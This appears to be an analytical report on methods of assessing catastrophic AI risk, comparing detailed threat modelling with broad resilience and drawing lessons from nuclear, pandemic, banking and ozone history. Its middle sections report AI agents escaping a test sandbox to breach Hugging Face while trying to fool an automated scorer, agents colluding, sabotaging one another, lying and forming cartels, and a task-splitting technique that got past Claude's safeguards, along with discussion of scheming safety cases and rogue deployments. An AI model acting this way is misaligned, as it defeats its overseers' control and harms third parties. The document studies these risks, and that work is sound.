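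Resilience also tends to be underfunded. Mengesha explains that the benefits spread across society while a few organisations bear the costs, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. Bengio and colleagues list a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI and up to £4 million in grants from the UK's AI Security Institute. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of several causes the pledge covers.

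### When recovery is impossible or too slow

Recovery is impossible after some harms, such as a patient's death or human extinction, and supporters of resilience mostly accept this. Wildavsky and Weiner wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that if the slightest error could cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". Mengesha agrees that prevention comes first for existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. But people can't always tell in advance which harms are irreversible. Short warned that environmental damage might be approaching a point of no return.

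Mengesha replies that even very reliable prevention will sometimes fail. If safeguards stop 99% of dangerous attempts, there is a 39% chance that at least one of 50 attempts will succeed. Many of the resulting harms will be limited enough to contain. Early detection and stockpiled medicines, for example, could keep an outbreak that kills thousands from killing millions.

Bengio and colleagues also count some preventive measures as resilience, including screening DNA orders for dangerous genetic sequences. This stretches the term, because screening blocks one specific threat pathway, which is the approach that people who favour depth already recommend. Their argument is the stronger one when harm is irreversible.

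Other harms are reversible but spread faster than people can respond. An attack that starts with 100 computers and doubles every day will reach 800 after three days and 102,400 after ten. Organisations can lose much of that time working out who should do what. Mengesha proposes that AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies settle this in advance by filing plans with a public authority. For each scenario, such as an AI model that has copied itself out of its developer's control, they would state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit.

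If the developer's plan relies on the cloud provider to shut the model down, and the cloud provider's plan relies on the developer, the authority could spot the gap before an emergency. Organisations might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Exercises can also reveal gaps in plans. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of exercises in which participants respond to an AI crisis under a simulated National Security Advisor.

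An attack that is over in an hour ends before people can coordinate a response, so only measures already in place can limit the damage, such as offline backups and networks that isolate infected machines automatically. Social changes allow more time, but institutions adapt slowly. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) describes an "adaptation-speed problem", in which AI enters workplaces faster than organisations can change how they manage the work. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends giving policymakers the resources to act early and making rules that respond quickly to new conditions. However, governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, as Bernardi and colleagues note.

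### Assumptions inside general measures

General measures still depend on assumptions about the threat. Bernardi and colleagues start their planning from a specific threat pathway, and Mengesha's proposal needs a panel to choose the scenarios. Gandhi and colleagues' trial covers only cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks, which AI companies' safety frameworks already emphasise. All three can therefore miss threats, as a risk assessment can. A general plan can also be designed around one threat, as the UK's pandemic planning was around flu. Gradual harms, such as a loss of doctors' skills, might never trigger an emergency plan.

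Even the hospital's backups depend on somebody noticing a problem quickly. If an AI system has been entering slightly wrong doses for six months, the backups will contain the same errors.

A measure that protects against one threat can make another worse. Narayanan and Kapoor describe three groups of "no regret" measures that should help however AI develops, including support for a free press, more technical expertise in government, and early warning systems. They also cautiously favour making powerful AI widely available, so that defenders can use it and society doesn't depend on a few companies. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, a danger they consider speculative. People who take that danger more seriously could support the "no regret" measures and still think it reckless to make powerful AI widely available.

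In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to avoid strategic disaster whatever course advanced AI takes. The measures for reaching that goal may work better in some futures than in others, so each needs the same kind of test against many futures as the hospital programmes.

The assumptions behind general measures are often easier to check. A hospital needs to know which services it can't do without, and that list changes much more slowly than the list of things AI can do. It can also disconnect part of its network for a day, under supervision, and see what stops working. If the pharmacy can't dispense medicines because the only record of patients' doses is online, the hospital has found a serious weakness without predicting what might exploit it.

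## Which risks detailed methods miss

People who favour breadth say that detailed methods overlook systemic, novel and combined risks, however large the budget. This is a more serious complaint than that an office has studied only four of 24 risks, because the office knows it has skipped the other 20 and could study them with more money. To judge the complaint, it helps to find the stage at which the methods miss each kind of risk, because a risk that nobody listed needs a different remedy from one that analysts listed but modelled badly.

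### Catastrophe without a decisive event

A threat pathway ends with an event, such as the hospital cancelling its operations. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh points out that most accounts of AI catastrophe also end with an event and calls this the decisive view. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, treats an existential catastrophe as a single event rather than "any combination of events that is bad in sum". Kasirzadeh's alternative is the accumulative view, in which smaller harms, none existential by itself, build up until they pass a critical threshold.

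Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises the "perfect storm" scenario that Kasirzadeh builds on this idea. In this scenario, AI assistants manipulate their users, digital and biological attacks become a greater threat, surveillance erodes trust, automation unsettles the economy, and people lose some of their rights. These harms weaken the institutions that would normally help society recover, until a chain of events causes an irreversible collapse.

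A small example with invented numbers shows how separate studies could miss this. Society's institutions start with a strength of 100 points and can recover up to 8 points a year. Each of the five harms reduces their strength by 2 points a year. An analyst who studies any one harm will find that institutions easily make up the loss, and even four together do no lasting damage. But all five take away 10 points a year, so institutions lose a net 2 points a year and are down to 60 after 20 years.

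A detailed method misses this risk at the stage when modellers choose their scenarios. They pick one kind of harm and estimate the damage from each occurrence as if the rest of society stayed the same, much as bank supervisors before 2008 checked banks one at a time. In the example, however, the damage from each harm depends on the other four.

Modellers tend to leave out slow social harms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) examines six risks. AI companies usually base their tests of dangerous capabilities on three of them (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control). The other three include gradual loss of control. Jackson and colleagues likewise exclude job losses and biased algorithms from the scope of their workshop paper. These choices show that slow harms get less detailed study, but not that they would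 ever add up to a catastrophe.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today both because people influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to keep them running. Wages have made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a strong reason to keep them productive and cooperative.

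If AI can do most work better or more cheaply, companies and governments have less reason to serve people's interests. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to rivals that don't. As wages shrink, consumers have less influence over what the economy produces. A state funded by taxes on AI companies can ignore its citizens, as some oil-rich states already do. This can happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asked.

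Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy state to correct an unhealthy economy can simply move the problem from the economy to the state. If the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs them. Companies that profit from AI can also spend some of their money to influence the government and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but have little say over their future. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

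Gradual disempowerment is hard to fit into an attack chain because it has no attacker and no obvious moment of failure, and the economy may grow throughout. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, and the complexity of new laws. They acknowledge that nobody has an outside standard for how well a whole economy or state serves people, so an analyst could measure all three and still not know how serious the problem was.

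Jedlička objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society moves towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička finds this implausible because people interpret new technology, organise for or against it, and fight over it. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

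The type of feedback makes an enormous difference in the invented example:

| What happens as institutions weaken | Strength after 10 years | Strength after 20 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| They still recover 8 points a year | 80 | 60 | Nothing left after 50 years |
| They recover only 8% of their current strength a year | 71 | 8 | Nothing left after 21 years |
| People respond, adding 1 point of yearly recovery for every 5 points lost | 91 | 90 | Strength settles at 90 |

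The same five harms lead to a collapse in the second row and a modest permanent loss in the third. Nobody has measured which row is closer to reality, so neither side can say how likely gradual disempowerment is.

Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to be weaker than history suggests. Societies have recovered from terrible governments, but those governments needed people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. A strike puts no pressure on an employer that can replace its workers with AI. This is a reasonable answer to historical examples, but it applies only once AI has replaced most workers. People could organise before then, while employers and governments still need them. Jedlička warns that even in that period, the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause abrupt social conflict.

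Defenders of detailed study reply that slow harms also happen in steps. Chin maps a pathway from hazard to harm for each of six risks, including gradual loss of control. For harms that involve feedback, Chin recommends methods such as STPA, the control-diagram method from the clinic example. An analyst could also trace how one tax office comes to rely on an AI system that its staff no longer understand, and where a safeguard might help. This would be useful even if nobody could estimate the probability of the whole decline.

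### Comparing each model with the last

Total risk can also rise unnoticed even when every harm is familiar and easy to measure. Many AI companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some companies compare the model with what people can do unaided, and others with an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model.

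Suppose a company may release any model that raises expected harm by no more than 10% over the company's previous model. Its first model causes $20 million of harm a year, and every later model adds the full 10%.

| Release after the first | Increase over the previous model | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | $22 million |
| 8th | 10% | $43 million |
| 17th | 10% | $101 million |
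| 24th | 10% | $197 million |

Every model passes, yet the harm has grown almost tenfold. A fixed limit of $100 million would have stopped the 17th model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline allows this kind of exponential growth, and calls the practice "bad risk management policy". Ziosi and colleagues mention a European transport rule that avoids the problem by requiring new systems to be at least as safe as existing ones. A similar rule for AI would keep the harm per model from rising, though the number of models could still grow.

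Comparing a model's risk with that of competitors' models also misses the harm that the models cause together. If five companies offer equally dangerous models, each can truthfully report that withdrawing its own would change little, because criminals would switch to one of the other four. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises Google DeepMind because its framework allows marginal risk relative to competitors to justify releasing a model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a related danger, that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

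But marginal risk is often the right thing to measure. Criminals used ransomware before they had AI, so a new model isn't responsible for all of it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* therefore recommends counting only the increase when AI worsens an existing danger. It recommends measuring that increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes a similar case for open-weight models, since one that only repeats what cheap tools can already do adds little risk. It also warns that a comparison on release day isn't enough, because users can later retrain the model and weaken its safeguards.

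Detailed methods can avoid the shifting baseline as easily as broad ones can, by keeping the baseline fixed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* compares every model with a world in which attackers have no language models, so the 24th release has the same baseline as the first. But this baseline will become harder to estimate as fewer attackers work without AI. It also doesn't work the same way for loss of control, because that risk doesn't exist in a world without AI.

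### Failures that nobody has described

Detailed methods miss a novel risk during risk identification, before any modelling starts, and incident data can't correct the omission. If a company has checked 1,000 runs of an AI agent for a particular failure and found none, it can be 95% confident that the failure occurs in fewer than about 0.3% of runs (3 ÷ 1,000). That is only mildly reassuring if it then launches 20,000 agents, since 0.3% of 20,000 is 60. But even this estimate requires the company to know what to look for. If nobody has described the failure, nobody checks for it, and a run in which it happened may be recorded as a success.

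Fixed capability thresholds have the same weakness. To set one, a company has to name a dangerous ability, write a test for it and choose a score that triggers action. The test can't reveal an ability that nobody thought to name. It also reveals little about the surroundings in which the model works. Lorica (2026) argues in *The model may not be your biggest risk* that a mediocre model with permission to change many files can be more dangerous than a stronger one in a "tight box". Companies could compensate by scanning for novel risks after release, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that only Meta had committed to doing so.

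### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. It had tried to isolate the test environment from the internet, and had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents began sending one another messages through a shared piece of software, found a way onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They did this to try to get a good score on the test, though nobody had told them to attack another company.

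OpenAI had seen some warning signs. Agents had first left each other messages in May. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents using the shared software as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained control of that software. They closed the routes they knew about, and tests resumed two days later. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand how significant the messages were. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

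OpenAI also invited outside investigators. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that the agents had been trying to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they had mainly been trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

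The incident is good evidence that a detailed assessment can miss a serious risk, because it happened while OpenAI was carrying one out. The test measured whether a model could exploit a particular flaw in a particular program, and its score would not have shown that running the test was dangerous.

It is less clear whether anyone had foreseen the danger. OpenAI first called the incident unprecedented, and its technical report attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The agents faced impossible tasks, kept trying for a long time and received messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, replies that researchers had anticipated all of this, since they had already warned of rogue groups of agents.

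Earlier assessments support Anderson on the general danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes two exercises from 2025 in which participants dealt with a loss of control at an AI company. The exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came closer to the specific danger. It studied agents inside four companies, including OpenAI, and concluded that they could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents could not yet make one very hard to stop, but expected this to change within months.

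The breach was not strictly a novel risk, because existing assessments already included events of this general kind. Those assessments were much less help with the details. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, lists five things she still had wrong after the news came out. For example, she had assumed that a few agents escaped separately, and had not expected hundreds to cooperate or to volunteer for experiments that might make them fail their own tasks.

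People who favour depth can fairly claim METR's risk report as a success, since it studied a single danger closely and drew on private information from the companies. They can add that a careful map of OpenAI's test environment would have included the software that all the agents shared. People who favour breadth can reply that somebody first had to think of rogue deployments as a danger worth studying. The incident supports both arguments, but it doesn't show how many other dangers nobody has thought of.

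### Too many combinations to study

Suppose an office had somehow listed all 24 risks that matter. It could still miss harms that arise from two or more of them together. There are 24 × 23 ÷ 2 = 276 pairs and 24 × 23 × 22 ÷ 6 = 2,024 groups of three. If each took one analyst three months, all six analysts would need eleven and a half years to assess the pairs and another 84 years for the groups of three. In total, there are 16,777,191 combinations of two or more risks.

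A quick look at each pair is more realistic. At fifteen minutes per pair, one analyst could review all 276 in 69 hours, less than two working weeks. If ten pairs looked dangerous, the office could add each of the 22 remaining risks to each pair, which gives at most 220 groups of three to consider instead of 2,024.

This shortcut fails when a harm needs three ingredients and no two of them look dangerous together. OpenAI's explanation of the breach roughly fits this pattern. The ingredients were an impossible task, which is usually just a faulty test question; persistence, which developers want; and messages between agents, which OpenAI says are not inherently a problem. OpenAI also warns more generally in its report that agents can combine weaknesses into "attack paths that may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately".

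### When several abilities improve at once

Analysts can underestimate the risk from a combination of events even when they model it. Suppose they think a new AI model is equally likely to be weak or strong at cyberattacks. Each step of an attack has a 10% chance of working if the model is weak and a 50% chance if it is strong. The average is 30% per step, so analysts who treat the steps as independent will multiply 30% by itself once for every extra step. The correct method is to calculate the chance that the whole attack works for a weak model and for a strong one, then average the two results.

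| Number of steps | If analysts assume independence | Correct result | Correct result ÷ independent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 9% | 13% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 6.3% | 2.3 |
| 6 | 0.07% | 0.78% | 10.7 |

With two steps, the missing four percentage points are the covariance of the two chances, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The error grows with every step, so splitting a pathway more finely can make the total less accurate. An office that relied on the six-step version would underestimate the danger by a factor of more than ten.

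Assuming independence overstates the chance of success when attackers need only one of several routes to work. With two routes and the same chances, independence gives 1 − 0.7<sup>2</sup> = 51% for at least one success, while the correct figure is 47%. Strong models tend to succeed at both routes and weak ones at neither, so a second route helps less than independence implies. Because the error can go in either direction, an analyst can't correct for shared abilities just by raising every estimate.

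Detailed methods can partly account for links between steps by making each step depend on the AI model's general ability. Murray and colleagues did this in their cyberattack models by tying the steps to benchmark scores, and Bayesian networks can represent more complicated links. But this correction covers only the abilities that the benchmarks measure, and two steps may also depend on the same untested skill, such as deceiving people.

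### Groups of AI agents

Combined risks are especially hard to assess when the things that combine are AI agents, since each can respond to what the others do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues (2025), sorts the possible failures by what the agents are trying to do:

- In miscoordination, agents want the same result but get in each other's way. Two assistants at the clinic might each assume that the other has passed an urgent message to the nurse.
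- In conflict, agents want different results. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic told several agents to convert the same software into different programming languages. The agents often tried to shut one another down, and some went as far as sabotage.
- In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to act separately, as OpenAI's agents did.

Hammond and colleagues also warn, in a passage that Anderson quotes, of dangerous abilities or goals "that cannot be ascribed to any individual" agent. An assessor who tests agents one at a time would miss these. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the hackers had Claude split the work into harmless-looking tasks, which they gave to other copies of Claude. Each copy saw only its own part, so its safeguards did not make it refuse.

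Anderson says the documents that companies publish with new models contain almost no tests of groups of AI agents. The exceptions are some basic tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena. Claude lied to other agents, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in that competition after a training change meant to help it resist hostile agents.

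Coordinated groups of agents are not always more dangerous than the same number of separate agents. Anderson cites an Anthropic experiment in which a coordinated group found about as many software flaws as separate agents that processed the same amount of text. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in a real attack, where agents can act in parallel before defenders respond, but the experiment didn't test this.

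Assessors can also study a group without studying every pair in it. The 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident could have formed 719,400 pairs, but most of their messages passed through one piece of software. An analyst who asked which systems the agents shared would have had a short list to check. Assessors can also test a whole group in the setting where it will work, as engineers test a complete aircraft after testing its parts.

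### An outside review of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to Google DeepMind, a model could cause such harm only if it understood its own situation well enough and could match the stealth of a highly skilled human. Its tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

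*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) checked this argument and compared the company's pathways to severe harm with a list the reviewers drew up themselves. The reviewers found several pathways that didn't require exceptional stealth. Staff might rely on AI so heavily that their safety checks deteriorate, which a later model could exploit. A model could do great damage just by being unreliable. The reviewers also found that the company's risk categories left out harms from several agents interacting and some combinations of risks, such as a person misusing a model that is also scheming.

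The reviewers support their point about stealth with two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a mistake in its software. Neither accident involved deception. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the reviewers define severe financial harm as a loss of more than $1 billion. The CrowdStrike outage meets that definition, since it cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The outage undermines the claim that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm, which is part of the argument that an AI model would need exceptional stealth, but it doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have caused such a harm.

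The review was also limited by how little contact the reviewers had with Google DeepMind. They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on the model's release or had written it only as research. Some of the missing pathways may also have been outside the case's intended scope.

Both sides can learn something from the review. Google DeepMind's analysts had built a careful argument on one theory of how harm would happen, and outsiders quickly thought of routes to harm that the theory excluded. But they could do so only because the company had written the theory down. The reviewers praise the safety case for being unusually explicit, and nobody could have searched for counterexamples to a one-line entry such as "scheming: moderate concern". The review took six people a total of about four person-months, so the office could do about 18 like it with its 72 person-months.

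### What modellers could add if somebody asked

The office could test whether an omission is a limit of detailed methods by asking modellers to include the missing risk. If they can, the method was capable of representing the risk, and nobody had asked the modellers to include it. Modellers can already hold a baseline fixed, make steps depend on a shared ability, or treat a group of agents as one attacker, so regulators could require all three without any new science.

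Detailed methods can only partly assess gradual harms. Modellers can diagram the feedback between wages, taxes and political influence, and show what would happen if it were strong or weak. Without data on its strength, they can't give a useful probability, only a range of outcomes, as in the example of the weakening institutions. An office could still use that range to decide what to measure.

Detailed methods can't model a risk that nobody has described, because they need a description to start from. Broad lists can't include such a risk either, so this limitation counts against depth only if broad searches are better at identifying new risks. A fifth detailed pathway helps identify new risks only if the modellers happen to notice one while building the pathway.

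Some outcomes also depend on the forecast. Jedlička gives the familiar example of a bank that fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. A published estimate that AI will put a third of office workers out of work could lead voters to demand limits that protect those jobs, or lead companies to stop training junior staff and so make the losses happen sooner. Modellers can include a guess at the public's reaction, but that guess changes the number they publish, which in turn changes the reaction.

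## What other fields learned from planning for a few scenarios

AI companies have been assessing catastrophic risks for only a few years, too short a time to learn the consequences of a narrow assessment. Reactor engineers, pandemic planners, bank supervisors and atmospheric chemists have assessed risks in their own fields for decades, and all of them have had at least one bad surprise.

### Nuclear power and the small leak

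The first regulators of American reactors couldn't calculate how likely an accident was, so they asked designers to imagine a set of credible accidents and show that the plant could survive each one. As Bartel explains in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (2016), a loss of outside power counted as credible and a meteor strike did not. The most serious of these "design-basis accidents" was the sudden rupture of a large cooling pipe, and regulators tended to assume that a plant able to cope with this could also cope with smaller leaks.

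But a small leak is a different problem from a large break. When a large pipe breaks, the pressure in the reactor collapses, so low-pressure pumps can pour in a lot of water. A small leak leaves the pressure high, so the operators need other pumps that can push water in against it.

Small leaks are also more common. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100. That makes one meltdown in a million years. If small leaks happen once in 1,000 years and the cooling fails one time in 50, they cause a meltdown every 50,000 years, which is 20 times as often. (These numbers are invented.)

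In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, recruited Norman Rasmussen of MIT to estimate the probabilities of reactor accidents. The Reactor Safety Study took nearly 60 people three years and covered two reactors. The team used fault trees, which start from an unwanted event and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it, and event trees, which start from a first failure and work forwards through what could follow.

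Officials had expected good news from the Reactor Safety Study, but it estimated the probability of a major accident at one in 17,000 per reactor per year. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a long-standing belief that the probability was about one in a million. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, in which a single fault, such as bad maintenance, disables several pumps at once.

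The study also had serious faults. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as regulator, asked seven experts to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed fault trees but were certain that the study had understated its margins of error. Data were scarce and some of the statistics were wrong. They couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and they doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed. An industry reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, also concluded that the margins were too narrow, by a factor of 13, but that the study's estimate of average risk was probably 12 times too high.

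Lewis and colleagues also complained that the NRC's research and rules didn't reflect what the study had found about small leaks and human error. The NRC paid more attention to the other criticisms. In January 1979 it withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, and by its own account the method was dead for the next two months.

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened and failed to close, creating a small leak. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent the signal to close. The operators thought the system had too much water, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and part of the core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the flow alone.

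The same kind of valve had stuck at another plant, Davis-Besse, in September 1977, and operators had made the same mistake. It had no serious consequences because the reactor was running at 9% power and someone closed a second valve after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer and the NRC both investigated, but neither told other plants what their operators should do.

American reactors had by then run for about 400 reactor-years. The old belief of one in a million per reactor-year implied a 0.04% chance of a major accident in that time, and the study's estimate of one in 17,000 implied a 2.3% chance. One accident can't confirm an exact figure, but this one was nearly 60 times likelier on the study's estimate. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island went further and said that such an accident should have been expected on the study's figures. It was presumably counting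 a wider class of accidents than the one-in-17,000 estimate covers.

Bartel notes that the study contained no sequence in which operators misread an instrument and turned off pumps they needed. After the accident, the NRC and the industry studied human error, fires and earthquakes in more detail. Some changes were still slow. The study had identified a total loss of power as an important danger in 1975, but the NRC didn't issue its rule on it until 1988.

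People who favour breadth can fairly cite Three Mile Island as a warning against short lists of accidents. But a very detailed model shifted attention to the small leak. A quick survey of experts would probably have missed it, since the one-in-a-million figure in an official 1957 study came from a poll of experts.

### A plan for the wrong pandemic

Hallett (2024) concludes in *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic, although many people in 2019 thought it was among the best-prepared countries in the world. Officials had told the health secretary that an influenza pandemic had a 3% chance of starting in any year, because there had been three in the 20th century, and that a "reasonable worst case" would kill 750,000 people.

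By June 2023 the UK had recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19. Lockdowns and vaccines kept the number down, but the planners had clearly not underestimated the scale of a pandemic. They had misjudged what the government would have to do. The Inquiry found that planners concentrated on coping with a disease's effects instead of stopping its spread, according to NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service trusts. The country had no system for testing and tracing that it could expand quickly. Its only pandemic strategy, from 2011, paid little attention to the economic and social harm a response could do, and ministers and officials virtually abandoned it when the pandemic began.

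Hallett accepts that influenza deserved priority as the biggest predictable threat, but says it should not have effectively excluded other diseases from planning. Planners already had reason to prepare for coronaviruses, because SARS had killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003 and MERS had killed hundreds more since 2012.

The government's public risk register of 2017 had a separate entry for emerging infectious diseases, with an estimate of up to 100 deaths. Anyone checking only whether the register covered new diseases would have been satisfied. But the entry needed a closer look, because it assumed that doctors would contain an outbreak as they had contained SARS.

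A single worst case is also a poor guide to a risk that varies this much. The influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 killed about 228,000, 5,000 and 37,500 people in the UK, and a government should not respond to all three in the same way. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports testimony from Mark Sedwill, head of the civil service in early 2020, that the government was slow to act partly because it focused too much on how likely the worst case was.

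Planners can also be too general, as they were in Wales. The Welsh Government's risk register for 2019 didn't mention pandemic influenza and put every kind of civil emergency under the heading "disruption event". The government's most senior official told the Inquiry that the entries were too generalised and had probably given false assurance.

Hallett made ten recommendations. In the one on risk assessment, which appears in full in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*, she asked the UK's four governments to stop relying on single worst cases and to assess a range of scenarios for each risk, along with long-term risks and how several risks could combine. She also called for a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, an independent body to advise on preparedness, and "red teams" of outsiders to challenge official advice.

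All four governments have responded. In July 2025 the UK government published a separate analysis of chronic risks, which build up slowly, and that autumn it ran a national pandemic exercise called Pegasus. But the risk register it published in January 2025 still described each risk with a single reasonable worst case, so the recommendation most relevant to depth versus breadth was one of the slowest to take effect.

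South Korea did better at first, largely because a 2015 MERS outbreak in its hospitals had led it to prepare for rapid testing. Its planners had also prepared for a particular disease, and they were lucky that the next one resembled it.

### Banks that looked safe one at a time

Before 2008, supervisors examined every large bank, often in detail, but they mostly failed to examine how one bank's troubles would affect the others.

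Suppose three banks each have $100 million of assets, funded by $94 million of borrowed money and $6 million of their own capital. The rules require capital of at least 5% of assets. A supervisor tests whether each bank would still meet this requirement after losing $1 million, and all three pass.

Then the first bank loses $3 million on bad loans. It has $3 million of capital left, enough to support only $60 million of assets, so it has to sell $37 million of the $97 million it still holds. The sale pushes down the price of those assets by 2%. The other two banks each own $80 million of the same assets, so each loses $1.6 million, although neither made any bad loans. Each now has $4.4 million of capital, enough for $88 million of assets, and has to sell more than $10 million, which pushes prices down again.

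Losses also spread through lending and fear. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, a money market fund that had lent to it could no longer repay its investors in full. Investors then pulled hundreds of billions of dollars out of similar funds, including many that had lent Lehman nothing. Ordinary companies that borrowed from those funds struggled to raise cash.

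Governments responded by making specific bodies responsible for the whole financial system. The United States created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, the EU created the European Systemic Risk Board, and the UK created the Financial Policy Committee. Regulators also required extra capital from banks whose failure would do unusual damage to others.

Bank stress tests changed too. In 2009 American regulators tested the 19 largest banks against the same imagined recession at the same time, and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. The test showed what would happen if many banks lost money together, but not how their reactions would make things worse. The Bank of England tried to include those reactions in an exercise in 2023 and 2024. It asked around 50 banks, insurers and funds how they would respond to a market shock, worked out the combined effect, and used the result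 in a second round of questions. Assessors could try something similar with companies whose AI agents trade or negotiate with one another.

A stress test's usefulness still depends on the scenario chosen. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after a rapid rise in interest rates cut the value of its bonds. The Federal Reserve's main stress-test scenarios for 2022 and 2023 were severe recessions with very low interest rates. The bank wasn't due for its first test until 2024, and it might well have passed a test based on either of those scenarios.

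### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described how chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms (Cl), which destroy ozone (O<sub>3</sub>) in two steps:

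Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>

ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can react again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. This was a complete threat pathway, and governments could see from it exactly what to restrict. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978.

Predictions of the damage were less stable. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 16%, but in 1984 it predicted only 2% to 4%. A year later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third.

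None of the models had predicted the Antarctic ozone hole. They covered reactions between gases, but not those on the surface of cloud particles. The Antarctic winter is cold enough for icy clouds to form in the stratosphere, and reactions on their particles turn chlorine into forms that attack ozone when the sun returns. The British team found the hole because it had measured ozone every year since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software flagged them as possible errors.

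In September 1987, before scientists had firmly established the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The treaty also provided for regular scientific reviews, and later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out. A 2022 UN assessment projected that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level by about 2066.

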